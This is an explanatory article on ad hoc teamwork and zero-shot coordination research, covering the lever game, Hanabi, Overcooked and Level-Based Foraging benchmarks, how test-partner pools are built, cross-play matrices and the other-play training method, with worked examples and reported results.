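# Ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination: testing AI agents with unfamiliar partners, and what the tests show about deployment

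## What ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination test

Ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination are research problems in which AI agents (programs or robots that choose their own actions) must cooperate with partners they did not train with. Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of building one agent that works well with such partners without being able to agree on a plan beforehand. Zero-shot coordination is the problem of finding a training method that lets separately trained agents work well together at their first meeting. Researchers study both mostly in small cooperative games, where they can count a team's points.

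Stone, Kaminka and colleagues posed ad hoc teamwork as a challenge to the field in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010). Their opening example is a bicycle accident in a park abroad. Several strangers rush to help and all want the same thing, but nobody knows who has a phone or first aid training, and they do not all speak the same language. Stone and colleagues expected machines to face the same situation, for instance when rescue robots from different parts of the world arrive at one earthquake site. Hu, Lerer and colleagues introduced zero-shot coordination a decade later in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020). Their example is self-driving cars from several firms that meet in new traffic situations every day. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues give a more recent example in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), where agents built on different companies' language models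 write code together in coding software.

### The basic terms

An agent's policy is a rule that sets the probability of each possible next action, given everything the agent has observed and done so far. Agents receive numerical rewards during play, and the return is the sum of these rewards over one play of the game, often with later rewards counting for a little less. In the games discussed here, every member of the team receives the same reward, so no agent can gain at a partner's expense. Each agent usually sees only part of the situation, and its partner may see a different part. Technical papers call a game with these features a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP.

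An agent's return depends on what everyone does, so it is defined only with a particular partner. J(π, σ) is the average return when an agent with policy π plays with a partner whose policy is σ. The best response to σ is the policy π that maximizes J(π, σ), but it can be useless with a different partner.

The standard way to train game-playing agents is self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself or with a fixed set of partners. This works very well in chess and Go, but Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain why the success does not carry over to cooperation. In a competitive game, the agent plans for the strongest reply, so an opponent who plays worse than expected only raises the agent's score. In the paper's worked example, the agent expects 3 points and gets 7. When the reward is shared, the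 agent expects its partner to do what is best for both. In the cooperative example, it tries for a joint outcome worth 8, but the human makes a different choice and the team gets 1.

Two players who make no mistakes can still fail if they hold different conventions. A convention is an arbitrary agreement about what an action means or who does what, and it works only if both sides hold it. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes robots that avoid collisions by swerving. Each training run settles at random on left or right, and either works within that run, but robots from separate runs crash half the time. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) gives a less transparent example from the card game Hanabi, where self-play agents may come to use the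 hint "blue" to make a partner play the first card from the left, which nobody could guess from the rules alone.

### The lever game

Hu and colleagues reduced the problem to a one-move game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers without talking. If they choose the same lever, both receive its payoff; otherwise they receive nothing. In the first case, every lever pays 1. The levers have no names or positions that the players could use, so neither player can do better than pick at random, and the expected return is 0.1.

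Lowering the payoff of one lever to 0.9, while leaving the other nine at 1.0, raises the best expected return for two strangers ninefold, because both players can now single out the same lever. Suppose each player pulls the 0.9 lever with probability p and otherwise picks at random among the other nine. Their expected return is 0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9. This is 1/9 (about 0.11) at p = 0 and reaches its maximum of 0.9 at p = 1, so both players should pull the 0.9 lever.

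In self-play, an agent practises with its own copy and learns that meeting on any 1.0 lever beats meeting on the 0.9 lever. It settles on one of the nine 1.0 levers, depending on chance events in its training run. It then scores 1.0 every time with its copy, but with an agent from another run it scores 1.0 only if both settled on the same lever. That happens one time in nine, so the expected return is again 0.11. Hu and colleagues ran the game with 30 random seeds, each giving a separate random start. Self-play agents reached 1.0 in training but failed when paired with one another. Agents trained by other-play, in which an agent practises with randomly relabelled versions of itself, chose the 0.9 lever both in training and with unfamiliar partners.

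| Agent | With its own copy | With a self-play agent from another run | With an agent that pulls the 0.9 lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play agent, settled on one 1.0 lever | 1.0 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Agent that picks at random among the nine 1.0 levers | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Agent that pulls the 0.9 lever | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

A tester who looked only at the first column would rank the self-play agent top.

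This argument depends heavily on the levers being unlabeled. If the levers were numbered, two people might well both pull number one. Game theorists call such an option a focal point, and the usual example is two friends who have lost each other in New York and must guess where to meet. Hu and colleagues exclude such cues on purpose, so the players have only the structure of the game to go on.

### Two problems, two answers

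The ten-lever game also shows how ad hoc teamwork differs from zero-shot coordination. Suppose a designer knows that the unfamiliar partner will come from a population of self-play agents spread evenly over the nine levers worth 1.0. None of them ever pulls the 0.9 lever, so an agent that pulls it earns nothing. Treutlein and colleagues point out that the best ad hoc agent for this population randomises over the nine levers, while the best zero-shot policy always pulls the tenth. Always pulling the same one of the nine works as well as randomising, since both earn 0.11 on average. That score is low, but no agent can do better with those partners in a single round.

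A designer working on ad hoc teamwork wants an agent that responds well to partners whose behaviour the designer cannot choose. The partner may be an old system that nobody can alter, or somebody else's product. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) lists three assumptions that define the problem: the agent cannot coordinate with its teammates before the task begins, it can change their behaviour only as far as their own policies allow, and all of them share an objective. Teammates may also have goals of their own, as a footballer may have a bonus for scoring, provided these do not conflict with the shared objective. The test that Stone and colleagues proposed compares two agents by putting each in turn into the same teams, so its result holds only for a stated set of possible teammates.

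A designer working on zero-shot coordination looks for a method that every party could adopt, and so can change how both sides behave. Hu and colleagues imagine several independent designers who must build agents for games they do not yet know, and ask which learning rule those designers should agree on. Under the current rules, as Hayler and colleagues state them, the parties may agree beforehand on a learning rule that refers to no particular game, but they may not share policies. Researchers disagree about how much agreement to allow. Treutlein and colleagues would let the parties share high-level ideas but not code, parameters or random seeds. They also dispute the claim that other-play is optimal.

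A second, less firm difference is whether the agent has time to adapt. Hu and colleagues note that work on ad hoc teamwork usually lets the agent learn about its teammates while they act together, whereas pure zero-shot coordination leaves no time to update a policy after training. If two players pulled levers for ten rounds and could see each other's choices, an ad hoc agent with a self-play partner could copy the partner's first lever and earn 1.0 in each of the remaining nine rounds. But a fixed policy may already include a rule such as "do whatever the partner did last time", and some newer zero-shot tests require agents to work out a convention during play.

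The term a paper uses is a poor guide to which problem it addresses. Mirsky and colleagues treat zero-shot coordination as a special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents always receive identical rewards. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses "zero-shot coordination" to mean training one agent to work with varied unseen partners, which is ad hoc teamwork under the distinction drawn above. It is safer to check whether the score is for a single agent or a training method, and whether the partners were trained by the same method.

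### The usual test games

Researchers often use the same three games, and *JaxAHT*, a 2026 software library for ad hoc teamwork research, provides ready-made test partners for all of them.

Hanabi is a card game in which two to five players see everyone's cards except their own and try to build five stacks, one per colour, for a maximum of 25 points. Players can tell each other about the cards they hold only through hints that name a colour or a rank. Hints are limited, so good teams use each one to convey more than its literal meaning. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, note that a team that makes three wrong plays scores zero under the published rules but keeps its points in much research, a difference that matters when comparing results.

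Overcooked is a simplified video game, built by Carroll and colleagues, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, then dish up the soup and serve it. Each serving earns both of them 20 points. In one kitchen layout the cooks mainly get in each other's way, and in another neither can finish a dish alone.

In Level-Based Foraging, agents move about a grid and collect food. Every agent and every item has a level. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) defines the rule that a group of agents can pick up an item if their levels add up to at least the item's level. It is hard to go for the same item at the same time as a stranger, because one partner may head for the nearest food and another may work through the items in a fixed order.

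Agents can score poorly with strangers in one of these games even when their conventions don't clash. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, suspected that Overcooked agents often fail because an unfamiliar partner leads them into situations they never met in training. They trained ten agents separately in the ordinary way and ten more whose practice games started from situations collected in mixed pairings. Every agent practised only with itself. In the layout where neither cook can finish a dish alone, the gap between agents' scores with themselves and with strangers was 61 points in the first group and 8 in the second. The researchers conclude that the original game is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination, and their new version hides information so that players have to interpret each other. The evidence is uneven, though, because in the ring-shaped kitchen a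 gap of 71 points remained even though the score with strangers roughly doubled, from 96 to 198.

### The score and the choice of partners

Whatever the game, a tester has to turn many pairings into one number. The usual number is the expected return over a distribution of partners:

V(π) = Σ p(k) × J(π, k)

Here k is a partner in the pool, p(k) is that partner's weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and J(π, k) is the agent's average return with that partner. Testers commonly give all partners equal weight, as *JaxAHT* (2026) does, so that V is a plain average. To score a training method instead of an agent, the tester also averages over the agents that the method produces. Yu and colleagues write the score in that form and remark that it depends heavily on which methods supplied the partners.

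In the lever game, V depends heavily on the partner pool. An agent that pulls the 0.9 lever has a V of 0 when the pool is nine self-play agents, one for each 1.0 lever. The same agent has a V of 0.9 when the pool is agents trained by other-play.

In a test, the tester chooses the pool of partners and their weights, but in deployment an agent meets whatever partners other people have built and switched on. Wang and colleagues describe this mismatch, noting that the training algorithm determines which partners an agent practises with, while the demands of the application determine which partners it meets. Holding some partners back for the test does not remove the mismatch. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) observe that a pool can be diverse and entirely new to the agent and still not resemble the partners it will meet in the world.

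How much this matters depends on the game, and we can calculate it for the lever game. Suppose a fraction q of the strangers pull the 0.9 lever and the rest are self-play agents spread evenly over the other nine. An agent that pulls the 0.9 lever scores 0.9q on average, and an agent that pulls one of the others scores (1 − q)/9. The two are equal when q is 1/9.1, or about 11 per cent. The designer should ship the first agent if q is higher than that and the second if it is lower, but can't learn q from test games against a pool of partners they made themselves, however many games they run.

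## Testing an agent against a pool of held-out partners

When designers cannot observe the partners an agent will meet, they usually test it with a pool of partners it did not train with. Researchers call these held-out partners, and they call the agent under test the ego agent. Most such tests are based on a procedure that Stone and colleagues set out in 2010.

### Replacing one member of a team

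The procedure compares two candidate agents. The tester needs a set of tasks, a way of scoring a team on a task, a pool of possible teammates and a minimum score. In robot soccer, each task might be a match against a particular opponent, with goals as the score. The tester then repeats five steps:

1. Pick a task at random.
2. Draw a team of two or more agents at random from the pool, keeping it only if its expected score on the task reaches the minimum.
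3. Remove one member at random.
4. Put the first candidate in the empty place, run the task, and add the score to that candidate's total.
5. Put the second candidate in the same place, run the same task, and add the score to its total.

The candidate with the higher total counts as the better ad hoc team player. Both candidates join the same teams for the same tasks, so neither can win by drawing easier teammates. They may know general facts about the pool, for instance that no teammate moves faster than two metres per second, but they don't know which teammates they will get in each round. The tester has to choose the number of rounds and the margin of victory, because the procedure doesn't set them.

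The minimum score in step 2 is a competence threshold. Stone and colleagues call an agent competent if it belongs to at least one team from the pool that reaches the minimum on every task. Without this condition, a low score would be hard to interpret. If moving a heavy box takes three robots and two of them never push, even an ideal third robot will fail.

The threshold applies to the original team, before the newcomer arrives. Two self-play agents that have settled on the same lever in the lever game pass easily, but either earns nothing with a newcomer who pulls a different one. The threshold therefore removes weak partners and keeps incompatible ones, which is what a test of coordination needs. In deployment, however, an agent may also meet a partner that is broken or half finished, and a test with a high threshold gives no evidence about how it will cope.

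The choice of tasks matters too. Wang and colleagues found that two of the usual Overcooked kitchens barely separate good training methods from bad ones, because even a plain self-play agent does well in them with unfamiliar partners. *JaxAHT* leaves both kitchens out of its benchmark for that reason.

Replacing exactly one team member can hide differences between agents. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, by Wang, Rahman and colleagues, gives the example of a warehouse where some robots on a team come from company A and the rest from company B. The paper illustrates the problem with a game in which three agents each pick 0 or 1 and win if exactly one of them picks 1. Suppose the existing agents each pick 1 a third of the time. A single newcomer then wins 4/9 of the games whatever it picks, so good and bad newcomers get the same score. If the same designer fills two places, one agent can always pick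 0 and the other always 1, and the team wins whenever the remaining agent picks 0, which is two thirds of the time. Two copies of any single newcomer, choosing independently, win at most 4/9 of the games.

### How the pool decides the winner

The verdict holds only "over the set of possible teammates", as Stone and colleagues put it, and a different set can reverse it.

Suppose agent A earns 10 points with partners of type X and 2 with partners of type Y, while agent B earns 7 and 6. If a fraction x of the pool is of type X, A averages 10x + 2(1 − x) = 2 + 8x, and B averages 7x + 6(1 − x) = 6 + x. A has the higher average when more than 4/7 of the partners (about 57 per cent) are of type X.

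| Share of type X in the pool | Agent A | Agent B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 | B |
| 1/2 | 6 | 6.5 | B |
| 4/7 | 6.57 | 6.57 | Tie |
| 2/3 | 7.33 | 6.67 | A |
| 1 | 10 | 7 | A |

A tester with one partner of each type would choose B. If the tester then added a second partner of type X, perhaps by rerunning the same training program with a new random seed, A would win. The result would change even though both agents were the same and the tester had learned nothing new about the partners the agents will meet in use.

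Wang and colleagues found that the ranking of five training methods in Counter Circuit, an Overcooked kitchen, depended on the pool of test partners. One method, COLE, builds up its practice partners by repeatedly adding an agent that coordinates better with those already there. Another, HSP, uses practice partners that have hidden preferences. When the test partners were ordinary self-play agents, COLE came first and HSP fourth. With the pool that Wang and colleagues recommend, the two switched places.

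### Where test partners come from

Self-play agents are the easiest partners to produce. A tester runs one training program with several random seeds and can also save copies partway through (checkpoints) to get weaker players. Other researchers can reproduce these partners exactly, and applying the method to a new game takes little extra work. Wang and colleagues object that such partners often behave alike and resemble the agents that many methods already use as training partners.

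How much partners trained with the same algorithm differ depends on the game. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) found that changing only the random seed produced enough variety in two simple coordination games. Wang, Rahman and colleagues checked teams trained for a pursuit game and for battles in the video game StarCraft II, and found that even teams trained with the same algorithm had learned incompatible conventions. A tester can run the same check by pairing the partners with one another before using them to test an agent.

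Hand-written partners follow rules a person has programmed. *JaxAHT* includes twelve for Level-Based Foraging. Six collect the food in an order fixed by a simple rule, and five choose each next item greedily, such as the nearest or the lowest-level food. The twelfth holds back until its teammate is standing beside the food. A tester knows exactly what such a partner will do and can sometimes program a perfect companion for it, which gives the highest possible return without any estimation. But somebody who understands the game has to write every rule, and the pool will contain only strategies that this person thought of. Hand-written partners also tend to be useless in any other game.

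A third source is a population of agents trained to be diverse. *JaxAHT* describes several methods for training such a population, which differ in their definitions of diversity.

Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) runs self-play many times with different random seeds and saves checkpoints during each run. The resulting partners vary in skill and conventions, but nothing in the training encourages them to differ, so how much they vary depends on chance.

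BRDiv (best-response diversity) trains each partner together with its own best response. It rewards high returns when a partner plays with its own best response and low returns when it plays with another partner's. Each partner should then need a different kind of help. The danger is sabotage, since a partner can get low returns with another partner's best response simply by not cooperating once it detects the mismatch.

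CoMeDi tries to prevent this. It trains partners one after another, rewarding each for doing well with a copy of itself and badly with the earlier partners. It also has each new partner practise starting from situations where two conventions have been mixed, and rewards it for cooperating from there. A partner that gives up whenever play looks unfamiliar would do poorly in that part of the training.

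In each round, ROTATE trains a partner to expose the ego agent's current weaknesses, maximizing the gap between how well the ego agent performs with that partner and how well a best response would. It then trains the ego agent with all the partners made so far. These partners are useful for finding failures, but they would make a poor pool for comparing two agents if ROTATE had trained them to exploit only one of the two.

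These methods save a lot of programming and can produce partners that no person would have thought of. But their inventors mainly wanted partners for training. If a tester uses one of these methods to make the test partners, an agent trained with the same method has an advantage over the others.

### Partners built by independent teams

Partners from independent teams avoid much of this problem, because the ego agent's designers have no control over how they behave. Stone and colleagues proposed pick-up soccer games at RoboCup, an annual international robot soccer competition, and the organisers introduced them in 2013 as drop-in player challenges. Three leagues took part, according to *The RoboCup 2013 Drop-In Player Challenges* by MacAlpine, Genter and colleagues. The organisers formed teams of randomly chosen players from different entrants, and no player knew its teammates or opponents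 before the game. However, the entrants received a standard communication protocol beforehand, according to MacAlpine and Stone's 2017 slides, *Evaluating Ad Hoc Teamwork Performance in Drop-In Player Challenges*.

These games need many robots and a lot of cooperation. In the Standard Platform League, where teams of humanoid robots play, only six teams entered the optional challenge in 2013. According to Genter, Stone and Laue (2015), the following year's competition involved 23 organisations and 300 minutes of play with up to ten robots on the field, or up to 50 robot hours. A researcher testing a new agent a year later cannot easily bring back the same entrants, but can reuse a pool of stored programs at any time.

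The scores also mix teamwork with individual skill. *RoboCup 2D Soccer Simulation League* (2017) cites a finding from all three leagues that agents better at ordinary soccer also tended to do better in the drop-in games. A league for adult-sized humanoids with only four entrants provides an extreme case. *RoboCup 2023 Humanoid AdultSize Winner NimbRo* (2024) records that the champions' robots scored every goal in their four drop-in games, which had a combined score of 26 to 0. They then won every match of the main tournament without conceding a goal.

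Stone and colleagues' procedure has the same weakness. A striker that ignores its teammates and scores anyway will earn a higher total than a weaker player that fits in well. A high total may be enough for someone who only wants to win the match, but it is poor evidence that the agent can coordinate. Comparing each entrant's drop-in rank with its rank in ordinary games partly addresses this problem. An agent that ranks several places higher when it plays with strangers probably has some teamwork skill that its playing strength does not explain.

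### Generating partners from reward functions

Wang and colleagues' toolkit, ZSC-Eval, generates a varied pool automatically. A designer first lists events that can happen in the game, such as a cook picking up a plate or putting an onion in a pot. The program then makes up preferences about those events by adding random bonuses and penalties to the ordinary reward:

r_w = r + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_mφ_m

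Here r is the game's own reward, φ₁ is 1 when the first event happens and 0 otherwise, and w₁ is the bonus or penalty for it. Limiting the size of the weights and how many are nonzero rules out very strange behaviour. Keeping r in the formula discourages the partner from sabotaging the task. For example, a cook with a bonus for handling plates and a penalty for handling onions is still rewarded when the soup is served, but will leave the onions to its teammate.

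For each set of weights, the program trains two agents together with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. One receives r_w and becomes a candidate test partner. The other receives only r and learns to work with the first, so it serves as an approximate best response. Repeating this with many random weights produces a large collection of candidates.

The collection may contain twenty cooks who avoid onions and only one who blocks the corridor, so the program next selects a smaller, more balanced set. It bases the selection on the companions, because two partners can look different, one favouring the left counter and the other the right, and still need exactly the same help. Testing an agent with both would then add little.

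The program counts how often each companion triggers each event and writes the counts as a vector θ. It measures the diversity of a set by the determinant of the matrix whose entries are the products θᵢ · θⱼ. For two companions the determinant is

|θ₁|² |θ₂|² − (θ₁ · θ₂)²

If one companion fetches three onions and no plates while the other fetches three plates and no onions, the vectors are (3, 0) and (0, 3) and the determinant is 81. If both fetch three onions and no plates, the determinant is zero. The program draws many sets at random, favouring those with large determinants, and keeps the most diverse set it finds.

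Finally, it adds earlier, weaker checkpoints of the chosen partners, picked so that the companion earns about half as much with them as with the finished versions. A range of skill matters because agents do not necessarily do better with stronger partners. Wang and colleagues found that current methods came closer to the best possible return with the weaker half of the pool than with the stronger half.

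Researchers still build pools this way. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) generated 24 candidate partners for each layout of a cooking game in which agents see only their surroundings. They selected 12 for the test and ran ten games with each.

This approach assumes, as Wang and colleagues state openly, that a reward function can express what deployment partners want. They acknowledge that somebody has to choose the events by hand, that a complete list is hard to make, and that such rewards may not fully represent the partners an agent will meet. For example, a program that freezes for ten seconds whenever its network connection drops may not match any combination of bonuses for plates and onions. Each generated partner has also trained with a companion that learned to suit it, which real partners may not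 have done.

The pool's weights may also differ from those in deployment, because selecting for diversity prevents one common behaviour from dominating the pool, while one may well dominate in use. In the example above, a diverse selection might contain one partner of type X and one of type Y, and B would score higher. If 90 per cent of the partners in use are of type X, A is the better choice, scoring 9.2 to B's 6.9. A pool like this is therefore better suited to finding out which kinds of partner an agent can handle than to predicting its average return in use.

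### Partners that adapt

Most test partners stick to one way of playing. Stone and colleagues expected tests to begin with such partners because they are the simplest case, but wanted later pools to include agents that know they are on an ad hoc team. The best an agent can do with a fixed partner is work out its convention and follow it, but when an adaptive partner can follow several conventions, the agent does better by finding out which ones and steering the partner towards the best.

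Sriraman and colleagues compare this to two strangers who each speak several languages, some better than others. If both go along with the first language that works, they may spend the whole conversation in one that neither speaks well.

To test for this, Sriraman and colleagues built two sets of partners, one fixed and one adaptive. The fixed partners are hand-written, and each follows a single convention. The researchers trained the adaptive partners as best responses to various subsets of the fixed ones, so each can follow some conventions but not others. An agent's score with a partner is its return as a percentage of the highest return possible with that partner. In one of the games, two agents must meet at one of several landmarks without agreeing beforehand on which one.

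When the landmarks differed in value, all four training methods earned between 93 and 96 per cent with fixed partners. With adaptive partners, the researchers' own method, ConventionPlay, earned 89 per cent, and the others ranged from 74 (Fictitious Co-Play) to 81. A test with only fixed partners would have missed nearly all of this difference. When every landmark was worth the same, the four methods scored about the same as each other with both sets of partners, as one would expect, since no convention was better than another.

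The size of the advantage may be overstated, because ConventionPlay practises with partners that can each follow a limited set of conventions, and the researchers made the adaptive test partners in much the same way. The other methods had no comparable practice. The results also come from only three training seeds and two simple games. In the other game, where two players must repeatedly choose matching actions of differing value, ConventionPlay did worst of the four methods when paired with a copy of itself, earning 60 per cent against 71 to 92 per cent for the rest. An agent that is good at leading followers may do less well with another leader, and if many firms adopted the same method, their agents would often meet one another.

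### When test partners resemble training partners

Partners labelled "held-out" can still be familiar to the agent. *RecBayes* (Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues, 2025) follows Stone and colleagues' replacement procedure, but its agent joins teams it has already practised with. The overlap is deliberate, because the study tests whether the agent can recognise a familiar team from limited observations. The scores are therefore not evidence of how well the agent would work with strangers.

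More often, the test partners are new but come from the same source as the training partners. Wang, Rahman and colleagues trained their agents with five teams, each produced by a different algorithm, and tested them with new teams from the same five algorithms. They call the new teams out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the ones in training, which is generous given that the same algorithms produced both. The test shows that the agents had not merely memorised five particular teams, but it doesn't show how they would do with a team from a sixth algorithm or one that a person had programmed.

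Suppose agent A from the earlier example practised only with type X, and 80 per cent of the test partners are new agents of that type. A's test score is then 2 + 8 × 0.8 = 8.4. If only 20 per cent of the partners in deployment are of type X, A's return there will be 2 + 8 × 0.2 = 3.6. The test score is more than twice that return, even though every test partner was new to A.

*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates practice partners from test partners much more sharply. Its benchmark, ICRL4AHT, uses the newer version of Overcooked, in which players see only part of the kitchen. The 80 practice partners were trained by reinforcement learning, using FCP, BRDiv, a variant of BRDiv, and CoMeDi. The test partners are all hand-written, in four families with five versions each. In the same situations, the two groups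 typically chose different actions more than half the time.

The tested agents were sequence models, which take a long record of past play as input and predict the next action. Such models can adapt during play without changing their parameters, and they had adapted well in single-agent tasks. Jing and colleagues hoped the agents would earn higher returns as they played more games with the same partner.

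Both of the benchmark's tracks use new partners. The partner track puts them in kitchens the agent trained in, and the layout track puts them in new kitchens. A lower score on the layout track could therefore come from the kitchen, the partner or the combination, and only a further test with familiar partners in new kitchens could separate these causes.

| Agent | Average return, partner track | Average return, layout track |
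|---|---|---|
| Algorithm Distillation, trained on records of an agent gradually improving | 8.1 | 2.6 |
| Decision-Pretrained Transformer, trained to predict an expert's action | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| AMAGO-Offline, trained to maximise return | 8.3 | 3.4 |
| Random actions | 7.4 | 8.0 |

None of the three learned agents clearly beat random play on the partner track, and all three did worse than random play on the layout track. Their returns stayed flat over 100 games with the same partner. Larger models, longer records of past play and direct information about the partner's actions did not change this pattern. The game deducts points for serving the wrong dish, so in one kitchen the first two agents averaged −7.9 and −15.9, while random play averaged zero.

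The random player's respectable average reflects the partners more than the agents. One family of hand-written partners can do the whole job alone, and in four of the six kitchens on the partner track, the team earned between 35 and 40 points with it whoever the other player was. Two other families contribute so little that returns with them were close to zero in most kitchens. Good teamwork could make much difference with only a few partners in a pool like this. The least helpful ones might not pass Stone and colleagues' competence threshold, depending on where the tester set it. The flat returns are stronger evidence of a failure to adapt than the averages are, although even an agent that adapts has little room to improve the return with a partner that needs no help.

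Jing and colleagues also tested the first two agents with new partners of the kind the agents had practised with. Returns were moderately higher than with the hand-written partners, though the agents still barely improved during play. Testing only with the familiar kind would therefore have produced a better result for the same agents. Some of the difference may be because the hand-written partners are harder to work with, and the comparison cannot separate that from the effect of familiarity.

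COLE's results suggest the same. It ranked first in Counter Circuit in a test with self-play partners. *JaxAHT*, using its own pool, also found that COLE did best with self-play partners, and suggests that COLE's practice population closely resembles them.

### Separate partners for tuning

Overlap can also enter through the choice of training settings, such as the learning rate, which researchers adjust by trial and error. If they try many combinations and keep the one that scores best with the test partners, they have fitted the agent to those partners even though it never trained with them.

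*JaxAHT* therefore uses three groups of partners. The agent learns with the training partners, the researchers choose its settings with the validation partners, and they use the test partners only for the final score. They tried up to 140 combinations of settings for each method and task, so the best score could be high by chance alone. If all 140 combinations had a true score of 60, and each measured score varied around it with a standard deviation of 2, the best of them would average about 65. Scoring the chosen combination again with the test partners removes that inflation.

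The three groups contain different partners, but some come from the same sources. The validation partners come from ordinary self-play, BRDiv, a variant of BRDiv, and CoMeDi, all of which also supply test partners. The test pool adds hand-written partners for every game and, for some games, partners based on records of human play. BRDiv and CoMeDi are also among the training methods the benchmark compares. The split therefore guards against choosing settings by luck, but it can still favour a method whose practice partners resemble some of the test partners.

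A tester can expose this kind of favouritism by reporting a separate score for each source of partners, as *JaxAHT* does for its learned partners. A stricter test would leave out one whole source at a time. For example, an agent could be trained and tuned without any CoMeDi partners and meet them only in the final test. If its score falls sharply, the earlier score depended on familiarity with that source.

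However, it is sometimes reasonable for the test pool to include partners similar to those used in training. Jing and colleagues point out that the partners an agent meets in use may partly resemble those it trained with, in which case testing it only with unfamiliar kinds would underestimate how well it performs. If most firms train their agents with the same few algorithms, for example, some overlap is realistic.

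## Testing a training method by cross-play

To score a training method rather than a single finished agent, testers usually run the same training program several times with different random seeds, then pair agents from separate runs. Researchers call this cross-play, and most papers on zero-shot coordination use it as their main test.

### The cross-play matrix

*Any-Play* (Lucas and Allen, 2022) uses a guessing game small enough to work through by hand. The first player sees a cat or a dog, and the second player has to guess which. The first player can send the message 0 or 1, or give up 5 points to lift a curtain so that the second player sees the animal too. The team gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. The first player can also leave at the start and take 1 point.

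Self-play agents settle on a code and score 10 every time, but whether 0 means cat or dog depends on chance. Suppose a tester trains three teams, in runs A, B and C, and 0 means cat in runs A and B but dog in run C. The tester then pairs the first player from each run with the second player from every run.

| | Second player from A | Second player from B | Second player from C |
|---|---|---|---|
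| First player from A | 10 | 10 | −10 |
| First player from B | 10 | 10 | −10 |
| First player from C | −10 | −10 | 10 |

The diagonal cells hold the self-play scores, where the players trained together, and the mean of these scores is 10. The other six cells hold the cross-play scores. Two are 10 and four are −10, so their mean is −20/6, or about −3.3, which is 13.3 points below the self-play mean. If many runs were split evenly between the two codes, about half the cross-play pairs would match and the cross-play mean would be close to zero.

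For any number of runs S, the two means are

SP = (1/S) × Σ J(i, i)

XP = 1/(S(S − 1)) × Σ J(i, j), summed over all i ≠ j

where J(i, j) is the average return when the first player comes from run i and the second from run j. Each pair of runs fills two cells, since either run can supply the first player. This matters in games where the two positions differ.

The gap between self-play and cross-play scores can be very large. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which four agents start in the middle of a grid and must each reach a different destination. There are 24 ways to assign the four destinations. Ordinary self-play agents scored 990 with the partners they trained with and 77 with partners from other training runs.

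A method with a small gap can still score poorly with strangers. In the guessing game, agents that always lift the curtain and agents that always leave at the start both have a gap of zero. Lifting the curtain scores 10 − 5 = 5 in every cell, and no other policy does better with strangers, while leaving scores only 1. In Kang and colleagues' results for Counter Circuit, the Overcooked kitchen, Fictitious Co-Play scored 103 in self-play and 107 in cross-play, a gap of 4 points. The researchers' own method scored 246 and 168, a gap of 78. A tester who ranked methods by the gap would choose Fictitious Co-Play, although the other method's agents earn 61 points more with strangers.

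The cross-play mean can hide a lot too. *Learning Intuitive Policies Using Action Features* reports agents that fell into clusters in a hint-and-guess game.

In that 2022 paper, agents did almost as well with others in their cluster as in self-play, but scored close to zero with agents outside it. A mean of 12 could therefore come from a method whose pairs all score 12, or from one where half the pairs score 24 and the rest score zero. Printing the whole matrix shows readers which it is.

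### How other-play removes conventions

Hu and colleagues designed other-play to close the gap during training. It uses a game's symmetries, which are relabellings that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. Swapping blue and red in Hanabi is one example. The game's five colours allow 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 such relabellings, including the one that leaves every colour as it is.

Self-play looks for the pair of policies that maximizes J(π₁, π₂). Other-play instead maximizes

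the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabellings φ

where φ(π₂) is the partner's policy with its labels changed according to φ. The agent must do well with every relabelled version of its partner, all weighted equally.

The training program picks a random relabelling for each player at the start of every game and applies it to everything that player sees and does. One player may see a card as green while the other sees it as red. The learning algorithm stays the same, so a researcher can add other-play to almost any self-play method.

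Two agents might use the hint "blue" to mean "play your first card". With the colours shuffled, the hint reaches the partner as blue only one time in five and otherwise arrives as another colour, which may mean something else to the partner. The convention adds little to the score, so training does not reinforce it. Rank hints always arrive unchanged, so the agents can keep using them.

Relabelling both players in the same way doesn't change their score, because the game is symmetric. Hu and colleagues use this to prove that an agent's other-play score equals its average score when both players' labels are shuffled independently. Two strangers who have each settled on labels by chance also have independently shuffled labels, so other-play prepares an agent for such partners.

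Hu and colleagues acknowledge two limits of the method. Somebody has to specify the symmetries for the program, and the method can fail to remove a secret convention that treats all the labels alike. One of their Hanabi agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are shuffled.

### The Hanabi results of 2020

Hu and colleagues added other-play to the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the leading reinforcement learning method for Hanabi. They also tested a version of SAD with an extra training task, predicting whether each of the agent's own cards is playable, discardable or unknown. For each method they trained 12 agents, three seeds for each of four network designs, and ran 10,000 games for every pairing.

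| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD with the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

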